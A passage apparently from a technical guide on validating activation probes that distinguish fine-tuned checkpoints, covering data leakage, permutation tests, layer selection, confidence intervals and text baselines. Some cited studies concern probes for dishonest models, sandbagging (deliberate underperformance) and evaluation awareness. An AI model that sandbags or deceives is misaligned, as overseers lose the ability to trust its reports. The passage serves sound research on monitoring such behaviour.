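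The choice of split affects some probes more than others. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compared random splits with splits by person for methods that detect a model's wrong answers to questions about scientists. With splits by person, the AUC of a small neural-network probe fell from 0.904 to 0.765 on a Llama model, from 0.867 to 0.681 on a Mistral model and from 0.863 to 0.713 on a Qwen model. A perturbation-based method lost at most 0.026 on any of the three. On the Mistral and Qwen models, the neural network scored slightly above or just below the perturbation-based method with random splits, but far below it on people not in the training data.

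In other datasets, grouping related examples in the same fold barely changes the score. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) fitted probes to detect errors inserted into solutions, then repeated the evaluation with all variants of a problem in the same fold. The AUC changed by no more than 0.003 in all five models, and in three it rose. The study also fitted probes on four types of error and tested them on the fifth, which addresses the separate concern that a probe detects the surface form of each type.

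Accuracy can rise when grouped folds replace random ones. Suppose the two ferry copies were identical and each contributed one row per question. A random split would usually put one row of a pair in the training set and its duplicate, with the opposite label, in the test set. A probe with enough weights to fit the training rows would mislabel those duplicates, and its five-fold accuracy would be about 10 per cent. Grouped folds would put both duplicates in the test set together, so the probe would get exactly one of each pair right and its accuracy would be 50 per cent. Random splits can therefore make a score too high or too low when each prompt appears under every label.

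Duplicates can also arise without repeated prompts. Zolfaghari became suspicious when probes almost perfectly separated models meant as uninformative controls, and found that some averaged activations were bit-for-bit identical. Short or formulaic responses can produce such copies, and the random folds had put them in both the training and test sets. When Zolfaghari grouped the duplicates and repeated the analysis, the controls remained separable, for a reason related to the checkpoints rather than leakage. Bersia and Gaintseva stored three copies of the activations for each fixed text in one of their settings. Their probes used about 100 rows per checkpoint, which suggests one row per text, but anyone who reuses all the stored data with random folds would be testing on exact copies of training rows.

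Groups sometimes overlap. If one question mentions ferry captains A and B and another mentions B and C, all questions about A, B or C belong in the same fold. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* links records that share an identifier and keeps each connected cluster in one fold. Its rules, fixed in advance, allow no score if the largest cluster holds more than 20 per cent of the records or if there are fewer than 25 clusters.

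Preparing the data can also leak information about the test rows. Suppose a researcher has 200 rows of 4,096 columns, filled with independent random noise, and half the rows carry each label. She uses all 200 rows to pick the 50 columns whose averages differ most between the labels, then runs five-fold cross-validation on those columns. A simple classifier based on the difference in averages would score almost 90 per cent, even though the noise is unrelated to the labels. If she instead picks the columns separately in each fold, using only the training rows, the expected score returns to 50 per cent. Choosing the layer using all the rows can inflate a score in the same way.

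Standardising before the split is usually less harmful because it does not use the labels, but it matters more when the test rows come from a new checkpoint, since the means then include part of that checkpoint's offset. Standardising each checkpoint separately is worse because it subtracts the offset that the probe must handle. *READER* and Zolfaghari both compute the means and standard deviations from the training rows alone.

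### Twenty checkpoints and five secret words

Bersia and Gaintseva's guessing-game experiment is the clearest example of a near-perfect score that does not answer the main question. It was a supporting check in a study of activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Of the four model copies trained on each secret word, two were "cooperative" and gave clues without saying the word, and two were "strict" and refused attempts to extract it. One copy of each kind was trained only on the game, and the other on an equal mixture of the game and ordinary conversations.

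They fitted six-way probes, with the base model as the sixth label, in five settings and at three layers, on about 2,100 rows each.

| Setting | What the model processes | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | A request for a clue and its own response | 99.6–99.9% |
| Refusal | An attempt to extract the word and its own response | 99.8–100% |
| Same text | A request for a clue and a fixed, neutral reply | 100% |
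| Think | A request to think of the word silently and its own response | 99.8–100% |
| Off topic | An unrelated request, such as a sum, and its own response | 98.3–99.7% |

The probe scored perfectly on identical text, where every copy processed the same words, such as "I understand", so it cannot have relied on what the copies wrote. The off-topic score shows that the probe can still tell the copies apart when the secret word has nothing to do with the task. But every checkpoint contributed data to both the training and test sides of each split. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that the scores therefore do not establish that a probe could find the word in a checkpoint it had not seen.

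It may seem that a probe would need something common to all four "leaf" copies, since they share a label. It does not. Put the 20 offsets, measured from the base model, in the rows of a matrix M with 20 rows and 4,096 columns. If the offsets are linearly independent, as 20 vectors in so large a space almost certainly are, then for any list y of 20 target values the weights

w = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹y

satisfy Mw = y. The researcher can set the targets to 1 for any four checkpoints and 0 for the rest, and there will be a direction that picks out those four. There are about 300 billion ways to deal five words out to 20 checkpoints, four checkpoints to a word. If the offsets are large enough compared with the variation between prompts, a linear probe could score highly on any of these assignments, including ones that put a "leaf" copy, a "moon" copy and two "wave" copies under the same label.

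To check whether the probe is relying on checkpoint signatures, the researcher would have to shuffle the words among whole checkpoints and fit the probe again. If it still scored near 100 per cent, the original score would be little evidence that the probe had detected the words. Shuffling the labels of individual rows would not reveal this problem, because it breaks the labels' link to the checkpoint signatures as well as to the words.

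### Transfer to other checkpoints

A second test in the same study comes closer to answering the question. Bersia and Gaintseva divided their data into 16 cells, one for each combination of cooperative or strict training, pure or mixed data, and four of the five settings, leaving out the off-topic prompts. At each of four layers, they fitted a five-way probe on each cell and tested it on all the others. Chance accuracy was 20 per cent.

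Each cell contains five checkpoints, one for each word. Two cells that differ only in the setting contain the same five, so moving a probe between them tests it on new prompts from the same checkpoints. The checkpoints change only when the training protocol or the data mixture changes. The 256 combinations at each layer break down as follows.

| Test cell compared with training cell | Combinations | New checkpoints | New setting |
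|---|---|---|---|
| Same cell | 16 | No | No |
| Same training, different setting | 48 | No | Yes |
| Different training, same setting | 48 | Yes | No |
| Different training and setting | 144 | Yes | Yes |

Of the 240 combinations outside the diagonal, 192 test unseen checkpoints. Bersia and Gaintseva plot the accuracy of each combination and describe the transfer as strong, but they do not average the results separately for old and new checkpoints. A probe that had learned only accidents of each run could still score well on the 48 combinations that test checkpoints the probe was trained on. On the other 192 it would average around 20 per cent, because learning five unrelated signatures would not help it identify five others. High accuracy on those 192 is therefore evidence against the idea that the probe found only such accidents.

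Even then, the new checkpoints are closely related to the old ones. The strict copies learned from the cooperative data with refusals and other examples added, and the mixed versions combined game data with ordinary conversations, so two "leaf" copies shared many training texts. All 20 runs also used the same recipe and the same seed, 42. In the notation above, the test varies the learned behaviour but keeps much of t and possibly part of e the same. Strong transfer supports the claim that training on the "leaf" material leaves a recognisable trace under several training conditions. It does not show whether other texts about a secret leaf would leave the same trace.

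In the hint setting, a "leaf" copy may talk about trees, so a probe could transfer between checkpoints by detecting that topic. The most useful combinations are the 12 in which the probe is trained and tested on different checkpoints and both cells contain the fixed neutral replies, because neither the wording nor the identity of a particular checkpoint could explain success there. However, the request before those replies mentions a secret word, so these combinations do not replace the missing off-topic cells, which would show whether the trace transfers when nothing in the prompt calls for it.

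### Leave-one-checkpoint-out validation

The transfer test fits each probe on only five checkpoints. Leave-one-checkpoint-out validation makes fuller use of the data. The researcher removes one checkpoint completely, fits the probe on the others, and tests it on the one she removed.

It is best to hold out one checkpoint of each persona at the same time, which keeps the training set balanced and gives 15 checkpoints for fitting and five for testing. Removing a single "leaf" copy from the 20 would leave three "leaf" copies in the training set and four for every other word. A probe with no real information would then tend to favour the other words and score somewhat below 20 per cent. The base model should be dropped, or at least left out of the score, because there is only one copy of it.

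Testing several personas together also allows their scores to be compared within a fold, which is useful because scores from probes fitted on different training sets may not be comparable. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes for the intent behind a prompt on 29 datasets, holding out one at a time, and accuracy fell below 3 per cent on at least one of them. One cause was a drift in the scale of the scores, which moved entire datasets to the wrong side of the boundary. On the seven datasets that contained both classes, a neural-network probe had an average AUC of 0.844, but only 0.747 when the study pooled scores from different folds. A new checkpoint with an unusual offset could cause the same problem, and if the test fold contained only that checkpoint, it would be impossible to tell whether the boundary had shifted or the probe's direction was useless.

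With K independent runs per persona, numbered 1 to K, the procedure is:

```
for each run number k from 1 to K:
    test_runs  = run k of every persona
    train_runs = all other runs

    for each fold F of the prompt groups:
        train = rows from train_runs, prompts not in F
        test  = rows from test_runs,  prompts in F

        choose the layer and the penalty using train only,
            again holding out whole runs
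        compute column means and standard deviations from train
        standardise train and test with those values
        fit the probe on train

        for each run m in test_runs:
            record the probe's accuracy on the rows of m

for each run m:
    average its accuracy over the prompt folds
report every run's average, and the mean over runs
```

The inner loop over prompts ensures that both the checkpoint and the prompt are new. If the score is low, the researcher can rerun the procedure without that loop, then with only the prompts held out, to see whether the new checkpoints or the new prompts lowered it. Choosing the layer by holding out whole runs requires at least three runs per persona. With only two, she has to fix the layer beforehand.

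Researchers should report results for each checkpoint, because the independent cases are checkpoints, not individual responses. A mean of 80 per cent could come from 20 checkpoints at about 80 per cent each, or from 16 that the probe always labels correctly and four that it always gets wrong. These results need different explanations, and collecting more responses from the same checkpoints would not help predict how the probe will perform on a new one. For the same reason, *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* calculated its uncertainty by resampling whole datasets as well as individual predictions, since two models trained on the same dataset are not independent.

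### One checkpoint per class

None of this is possible with one checkpoint per persona. Suppose the researcher has one Norvane copy and one Pelluma copy. If both appear in the training set, the probe has access to their complete offsets. If one is missing, the probe has no examples of that company and cannot learn the label. Holding out prompts, topics, positions and settings does not change this, because the labels "Norvane" and "first checkpoint" apply to exactly the same rows, and no calculation on those rows can tell them apart.

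Zolfaghari used this design, with one honest and one dishonest adapter in each comparison. As a control, Zolfaghari trained two more adapters for each base model on random subsets of data unrelated to the honesty distinction and fitted probes to separate them. The probes' AUC was between 0.99 and 1.00 from the first layer onwards, about the same as for the honest and dishonest adapters. Near-perfect separation therefore requires no difference in honesty, though this is not a pure measurement of e because the control adapters differed in their data samples as well as in their runs.

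Zolfaghari then asked whether the two kinds of separation use the same direction. The average absolute cosine similarity between the control direction and the honesty direction was between 0.016 and 0.048, which Zolfaghari takes as some evidence that the two signals are largely distinct. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because overlap would be low even if the honesty direction came entirely from incidental differences between its own two runs. Those differences would have no reason to match the differences between two other runs, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. A control pair can show that run signatures are large enough to explain a score, but researchers cannot use it to subtract the signature of a different pair.

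The probes transferred almost perfectly from one benchmark to another, yet when Zolfaghari reworded held-out TruthfulQA questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. This is surprising, because rewording a question seems a smaller change than replacing it with one about physics. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on surface wording, but also notes that the adapters in this experiment may have had a different LoRA configuration, because the original computing environment was lost. If the direction came from one set of adapters and the reworded activations from another, the experiment changed the checkpoint as well as the wording, and a probe that relied on run signatures would fail in the same way. Zolfaghari also trained Gemma-2-2B with three seeds, but this does not settle whether the probes relied on run signatures, because each probe was fitted and tested within one seed.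 The AUCs on MMLU were between 0.994 and 0.999, which shows that separability recurs across seeds, but not that the same direction works in all three.

Separating persona from training run requires at least four checkpoints, two trained independently for each of two personas. The researcher fits the probe on one Norvane checkpoint and one Pelluma checkpoint, tests it on the other two, then swaps the pairs. If each checkpoint was also trained on its own set of documents, written separately from the other set about the same company, the probe's success on the held-out pairs would be evidence against explanations based on t as well as e.

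Four checkpoints are enough to run the test but too few for a convincing result. They can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so if the personas left no common trace, the correct division would still score best one time in three. With four runs per company, that chance falls to one in 35. If documents and seeds change together, either could also be responsible for a failure. To separate the two, the developer needs at least eight checkpoints, with two sets of documents for each company and two seeds for each set. The researcher can then hold out a seed while keeping the documents, or hold out the documents.

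### Which seeds to vary

"A new seed" can mean several things. It may change only the order of the training documents, or it may also change the random starting values of the adapter, and the second matters for LoRA. In the usual set-up B starts at zero and A starts with random values, so the first step of training changes only B. For plain gradient descent, and ignoring LoRA's scaling factor, the adapter then adds the following vector for a new input x:

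BAx = −η Σₜ gₜ (xₜᵀAᵀA x)

This is the earlier expression for full fine-tuning, with xₜᵀAᵀA x in place of xₜ·x. If the entries of A are random and suitably scaled, the two are equal on average, but any particular A introduces errors. At rank 32, the typical error for two inputs at right angles is 1/√32, or about 18 per cent, of the product of their lengths. Runs that start from the same A have the same errors at this stage, so their offsets are more alike than the training texts alone would make them.

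If seed 42 also set the adapters' starting values in the guessing-game experiment, all 20 copies began with the same random matrices. This could make the "leaf" runs look more alike, and so make it easier for a probe to transfer between them than to a "leaf" copy trained from a different start. It would not directly help a probe tell "leaf" from "moon", since the copies for both words had the same start.

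The developer should therefore draw a new A for every run, or use the same list of seeds for each persona and hold out the same seed for all of them. The developer should not give each persona its own fixed seed, because every Norvane copy would then start from one matrix and every Pelluma copy from another. The starting values would predict the label perfectly, even in every held-out checkpoint.

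## How high must a score be to beat chance?

With two equally common labels, random guessing is right half the time on average. A probe that has learned nothing about model identity can still score far above or below 50 per cent, depending on how many independent cases the researcher has and how many layers she tries.

### Fitting any labels at all

Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a flat boundary in d dimensions can separate any labelling of up to d + 1 points, provided the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). For n points, the number of labellings it can separate is

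2 Σₖ C(n − 1, k), with k running from 0 to d

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. In a plane, a straight line can separate all eight labellings of three points and 14 of the 16 labellings of four. In 4,096 dimensions, a probe can fit every labelling of 4,097 rows and exactly half the labellings of 8,194. Perfect accuracy on the 200 rows used for fitting is therefore no evidence of anything. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) makes the same point about its own probe, which had 8,192 inputs and 100 examples.

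A probe with a strong L2 penalty can still classify nearly all of its training rows correctly when the labels are meaningless. With balanced labels, the probe's direction approaches the difference between the two class averages as the penalty grows. Suppose there are 200 rows, 100 in each class, and their 4,096 columns contain only independent noise with a variance of 1. Each row is included in its own class's average, which moves its score about 4,096/100, or 41, toward the correct side. The other rows add random noise with a standard deviation of about 9, so nearly every row ends up on the correct side. The penalty is still useful because it often improves accuracy on new rows.

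### Control tasks

A probe can also do well on held-out rows by memorising, if something it memorised recurs in them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They were predicting parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison they built a control task, in which they gave every distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn the control task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

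selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes look equally good on the real task, but the large neural network could have reached its score almost entirely by memorising words. Training on fewer examples or penalising large weights could also raise selectivity. Dropout, then the most popular remedy, did not reliably raise it. This method randomly disables parts of a network during training.

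For model identity, checkpoints take the place of words. The researcher gives each checkpoint a random label, uses it for all of that checkpoint's rows, and tests the probe on new prompts. If the probe scores 97 per cent on these labels and 99 per cent on the real ones, checkpoint signatures could explain nearly all of its success. Giving each row its own random label would not work as a control, because nothing the probe memorised would help on the test rows. With one checkpoint per company, the only other way to assign the labels is to swap the two names, so the control accuracy equals the real accuracy and selectivity is zero.

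*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind selectivity, that a probe's success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74 per cent on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other results suggested the opposite. If the probe alone were responsible, the representation would not affect the score. Yet in Hewitt and Liang's own figures, the same kind of linear probe scored about 76 per cent on the control task with an untrained network, 71 per cent with ELMo's first layer and 65 per cent with its second. Control accuracy therefore partly measures how easily a probe can recognise the word from the activations. This complicates comparisons between probes, but it is less of a problem for checkpoints, because how easily a probe can recognise them is what the researcher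 wants to know.

Another reply, from information theory, is that a flexible enough probe can recover any property computable from the input, so accuracy means little without a baseline. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a study of probes for detecting whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions, attributes this argument to Voita and Titov and to Pimentel and colleagues.

### Permutation tests

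A permutation test asks how well the same procedure would score if the labels meant nothing. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole analysis and records the score, then does this many times. The resulting range of scores is the permutation null. If b of w shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (w + 1)

Adding 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible ones. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which this formula is exact. Much software instead reports b/w, which can be zero, and *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) shows that using b/w makes false positives more likely. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/201, or about 0.005. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports this value for all five representations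 it tested, which means only that no shuffle matched the real score.

The analysis has to refit the probe after each shuffle. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes this from keeping the fitted probe and shuffling only the test labels, which doesn't account for how much the probe itself would vary. Braun compared two similar approaches in simulations with no real effect. Resampling the test items with the probe held fixed gave false positives up to 9 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a permutation test that refitted the probe.

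The same applies to any other quantity estimated from the data. Braun subtracted an estimated baseline from the probe's scores to allow for differences in wording between two sets of questions, but kept that baseline fixed during the shuffles. When Braun included the uncertainty in the baseline, the p-value of one result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

### Shuffling whole runs

A permutation test is valid only if the shuffled labellings would have been as likely as the real one if there were no effect. Rows from one checkpoint share an offset, so the researcher cannot treat them as independent draws. If she shuffles the labels of 200 individual rows from the two ferry copies, the null distribution has a standard deviation of roughly 3.5 percentage points, and any score above about 56 per cent looks significant, even though checkpoint signatures could easily produce it. She should instead shuffle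 the labels of independent units, which for a claim about personas are training runs.

In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) applied this principle to prompts. They fitted probes to predict how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question, using 144 prompts written around 18 scenarios. In each of 1,000 permutations, they drew one relabelling per scenario, used it for all the scenario's prompts and refitted the probe.

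When labels are shuffled across training runs, there can be very few possible shuffles. Suppose the developer trains three Norvane runs and three Pelluma runs. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six get the label "Norvane". For each one, the researcher averages the probe's accuracy over all nine ways of holding out one run per company, so that the score does not depend on an arbitrary pairing. Swapping the two names everywhere leaves the grouping unchanged, so the score stays the same. Even if the real labeling scores highest, the swapped version ties with it, so p cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.10.

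The limit is higher if the developer used the same list of seeds for both companies. Runs that share a seed are not independent, so the researcher can swap labels only within each such pair. With k seeds, there are 2ᵏ possible label assignments, which again come in mirror pairs.

| Runs per company | Assignments, separate seeds | Smallest p, separate seeds | Smallest p, matched seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
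| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

The developer needs at least four runs per company with separate seeds, or six with matched seeds, before the test can reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Adding prompts does not make up for missing runs. With one run per company, no test is possible because the only two assignments are mirror images.

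More labels allow a much stricter test. Bersia and Gaintseva's 20 checkpoints would be enough for one, because shuffling the five secret words within each of the four training conditions gives about 1.7 million distinct groupings.

### The best of many layers

Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, and a researcher who fits a probe at each one will naturally notice the best score. Suppose she tests each probe on 30 items with two equally likely labels, and the activations contain no information about the labels. Each probe then has a 2 per cent chance of scoring at least 70 per cent (21 of 30). If the 42 scores were independent, the highest would reach 70 per cent about three times in five, and would average close to 70 per cent.

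Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their scores rise and fall together and the real inflation is smaller than it would be if the layers were independent, but it still occurs in practice. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shuffled the labels of probes that predict whether a model's medical answers are correct. The average AUC over all layers was 0.488, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. But the best layer scored above 0.5 in 15 of 16 combinations of model and writing style, and reached 0.622 in one. With the real labels, the scores were between 0.71 and 0.77, so the study's conclusion holds, but a score of 0.62 would have been very weak evidence that the probe worked.

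With more data and a stronger signal, the inflation from picking the best layer can be negligible. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probed what models encode about the letters in words, compared the highest accuracy among 12 layers with the accuracy at a layer chosen on separate folds. The average difference ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points across tasks.

If a probe's layer was chosen for its high score, the layer for the chance baseline has to be chosen the same way. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used six datasets to compute probe directions meant to separate test prompts from ordinary use, at 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For each dataset they picked the layer with the highest AUC on one benchmark and reported that AUC, which ranged from 0.64 to 0.83. The probe they went on to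 use scored 0.816, while random directions at the same layer scored 0.517. The best of 80 random directions, one per layer, would have been a fairer baseline. It would probably still have scored below 0.816, but it might have come much closer to the 0.64 of the weakest probe.

A permutation test can account for the search over layers if the researcher records the highest score across all layers in each shuffle and compares the real maximum with those. Testing each layer separately requires many more shuffles. *From Behavior to Mechanism* predicted whether Llama-3.3-70B would answer a request or ask for clarification, using 20 layers and 200 shuffles for each. From layer 16 onwards, the real labels gave a higher score than every shuffle, so p ≈ 0.005. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which is lower than 200 shuffles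 can produce. The result is still convincing because balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each label) stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 across half the model's depth.

### Nested cross-validation

Choosing a penalty or a type of classifier by its test score inflates that score, just as choosing a layer does. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, tried 124 variants of common classifiers on gene-expression data with shuffled labels. The best variant had a median error rate of 41 per cent on a prostate cancer dataset and 31 per cent on a colon cancer dataset. Unequal class sizes in the colon cancer dataset also make a low error rate easier to reach.

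Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 columns of pure noise. They tuned a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, by cross-validation and looked at the error rate for the best settings. It was below 30 per cent in 38 per cent of the datasets, although the tuned classifiers did no better than chance on new data. Nested cross-validation removed nearly all of this bias. It uses one loop to choose the settings and another to measure the result:

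1. Set aside one outer fold, keeping related rows together.
2. Divide the remaining data into inner folds with the same grouping.
3. For every combination of layer, token position and penalty, fit the probe on all but one inner fold, score it on the one left out, and average over the inner folds.
4. Take the combination with the best average and refit the probe on all the data outside the outer fold.
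5. Score that probe once on the outer fold.
6. Repeat with each outer fold and average the scores.

The search for settings does not use the outer fold, so it cannot inflate the score on that fold. The chosen layer may differ between outer folds, which is acceptable because the average score describes the whole procedure rather than one layer. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, for example, Di Cicco (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks would pass its tests, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. Di Cicco made 50 random outer splits and in each one chose among eight layers and five penalties by five-fold cross-validation. The procedure chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, and each of the other layers at least twice. The average AUC on the outer test data was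 0.881.

Two simpler methods also avoid using the test data to choose settings. EleutherAI set aside 20 per cent of each dataset for evaluation and chose the penalty by cross-validation on the rest. This takes less compute, but the result depends on one split. Kong and Li fixed the layer, the position and the penalty before they looked at their main test set. Fixing the settings in advance is often the best choice when there are only a handful of training runs, because holding out runs twice leaves few for fitting the probe.

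### Scores below chance

Some probes score well below chance, usually because of how the data were split, as with the duplicate rows from two identical ferry copies. Suppose the researcher takes one checkpoint for each of the five secret words and gives all five the same fixed texts. She then tests a surface baseline, a classifier that receives only the visible text, and holds out one copy of one text at a time. The training data still contain four copies of that text, each with a different wrong label. If the classifier relies on matching texts, it will score zero. When she holds out all five copies together, the score returns to chance, exactly 20 per cent.

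A score of zero can also be luck when there are few items. The probability of getting no correct answers in k independent five-way guesses is 0.8ᵏ, which is 11 per cent for 10 items and 1 per cent for 20. A score of 0 out of 10 could therefore plausibly be luck, but 0 out of 20 suggests a problem with the split.

The effect does not require repeated texts. With 10 rows from each ferry copy, holding out one row leaves its label in the minority, as holding out a single "leaf" copy did, so a classifier that always picks the more common label among the remaining rows is always wrong. Individual words can cause a weaker version of the effect. Suppose "harbour" occurs in ten responses, five from each copy, and a random split puts four of the Norvane responses and one of the Pelluma responses in the training half. The probe learns to associate "harbour" with Norvane, but four of the five test responses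 with that word come from Pelluma.

Reversing the predictions of a probe that scores below chance, then claiming a high score, is invalid. *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability* explains why. Its classifiers did well on their training data even where they scored below chance on test data, so the researchers had no evidence before the test that they should reverse the predictions. The paper treats such scores as an absence of skill. *Distributed Neural Processing Predictors of Multi-dimensional Properties of Affect*, a brain-imaging study, observed below-chance scores with 40 training examples of 36,594 dimensions each, but not with 31 times as many examples.

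A permutation test can correct for a split that pushes scores down, provided the shuffles preserve the arrangement that lowers them. For the five secret words, this means shuffling the labels only among the five copies of each text. The surface baseline would then score near zero in every shuffle, so its score of zero on the real labels would not be unusual.

### Confidence intervals

If a probe's true accuracy is a, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n independent test items is √(a(1 − a)/n). With 100 items and an accuracy near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent interval extends about 10 percentage points either way. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, found errors of this size in brain-imaging studies with 100 samples, and warned that estimating them from the variation between folds makes them look much smaller.

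Repeating cross-validation with new random splits reuses the same data, so the repetitions are not independent. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) tested probes on pure noise and treated five repetitions as independent. A test meant to give 5 per cent false positives then gave 22 to 37 per cent. Without that mistake, the test still usually gave 7 to 11 per cent, because probes fitted on overlapping folds make related errors. They corrected for this by multiplying the standard error by 1.4.

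Rows from one checkpoint are also related. If each checkpoint contributes m rows, and ρ is the correlation between whether the probe gets two rows from the same checkpoint right, then n rows are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 checkpoints, 100 rows each and ρ = 0.3, the 2,000 rows are worth about 65. At 80 per cent accuracy the interval widens from about 2 percentage points either way to about 10.

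The researcher can avoid estimating ρ by calculating one accuracy per checkpoint and treating those as her data. For K checkpoints with mean accuracy ā and standard deviation s, the interval is

ā ± t · s/√K

where t comes from Student's distribution and is 2.09 for 20 checkpoints. If all 20 have a true accuracy of 80 per cent and contribute 100 independent rows each, the interval is about 78 to 82 per cent. If the probe is always right about 16 checkpoints and always wrong about four, the mean is the same but the interval is 61 to 99 per cent. Both intervals are slightly too narrow, since the probes share training data.

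A researcher can also use a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole clusters with replacement, recalculates the accuracy each time and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results. Kong and Li drew 2,000 samples this way, using complete pairs of prompts as the clusters. As with held-out data, the right cluster depends on the claim. She would resample prompts for a claim about new prompts, checkpoints for a claim about new checkpoints, and both for a claim about both.

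Counts of comparisons can mislead in the same way. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) fitted probes on each of 25 reasoning tasks and tested them on the other 24. In both models, 587 of the 600 combinations scored above chance. That is strong evidence of some transfer, but the combinations reuse the same 25 datasets, so they provide much less evidence than 600 independent results would.

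Neither interval works when the probe labels every row of every held-out checkpoint correctly, because the standard deviation is then zero and every bootstrap sample scores 100 per cent. The researcher can instead count each checkpoint as one success and calculate a lower limit for the true success rate. For K successes out of K independent checkpoints, the one-sided 95 per cent lower limit is 0.05^(1/K). This is 86 per cent for 20 checkpoints and 61 per cent for six (three for each ferry company), however many prompts she used.

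## Is the probe reading the model's state or only the text?

A probe can pass every significance test and still depend only on wording. If the Norvane copy mentions boats more often than the Pelluma copy, the activations over its responses reflect those words, and a probe can use those activations to tell the copies apart. The probe might also work on new prompts and new training runs, but a word count would work equally well.

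Text alone can reveal which model wrote it. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained classifiers on text to catch sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. Because the classifiers had learned to recognise the models, they caught 89 per cent of the deceptive texts when the test data mixed several models' writing, but only 2 per cent when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model.

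### Surface baselines

The simplest surface baseline (a classifier that receives only the text) uses a bag of words. The researcher counts how often each word occurs in each text, ignoring word order, and fits a logistic regression to the counts. A common refinement, TF-IDF, multiplies the count of word w by log(N/n_w), where N is the number of texts and n_w is the number that contain w. This gives rare words more weight. The researcher uses the same texts, labels and folds as for the probe, and computes the vocabulary and n_w from the training texts only.

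The baseline should receive the text that could have influenced the activation. Since attention draws only on earlier tokens, this depends on the position.

| Position of the probe | Text for the baseline |
|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | The prompt |
| First token of the response | The prompt and that one token |
| Average over the response | The prompt and the whole response |

Fitting separate baselines on the prompt and the response also helps. If both ferry copies receive the same prompts, a prompt baseline can do no better than chance, and only the responses can contain clues to the label.

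The probe and the baseline label the same rows, so the researcher can compare them directly. For each independent unit i, such as a checkpoint, she calculates the difference dᵢ between the probe's accuracy and the baseline's. She then finds a confidence interval for the average of dᵢ in the same way as for a single accuracy.

A bag of words misses anything that depends on word order, so researchers sometimes try a language model as a stronger baseline. *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content* compares an activation-based classifier with both TF-IDF and Claude Opus 4.6, which saw only the output text. But when Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared several kinds of monitor on seven tasks, TF-IDF scored higher on average than the language models they tried.

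Another option is to run the text through a network with little or no training and fit the same probe to its activations. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* tracked a probe for harmful prompts over the training of OLMo, an open language model. The AUC was already about 0.9 near the start, when the network had learned almost nothing, probably because a few words were enough to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A high AUC on the fully trained model would therefore be weak evidence that training had produced a representation of harm.

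What a comparison with text can show depends on the design. With persona prompts the weights stay the same, so the activation is a function of the text and cannot contain more information about the label. In the notation of information theory,

I(z; h(x)) ≤ I(z; x)

where z is the label, x is the text and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Some text classifier must therefore do at least as well as the best probe, although it may have to be a complicated one. With several checkpoints, the activation h_m(x) also depends on the weights of model m, so a probe can beat every possible text baseline.

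### Corporate identity in the prompt

Danilo Canivel used both designs in *Corporate Identity Awareness & KPI-Driven Behavior in LLMs*, a March 2026 student project for a course at BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety. In the prompted phase, Canivel left the weights of Gemma-2-9B-IT unchanged and varied the system prompt. In four conditions, the prompt told the model that it was Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. In a fifth, it named no company, and in the sixth there was no system prompt. Canivel ran 129 queries in each condition, for 774 completions, and fitted six-way probes at several positions. Chance accuracy was 0.167.

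| Activation | Probe accuracy | Bag-of-words accuracy |
|---|---|---|
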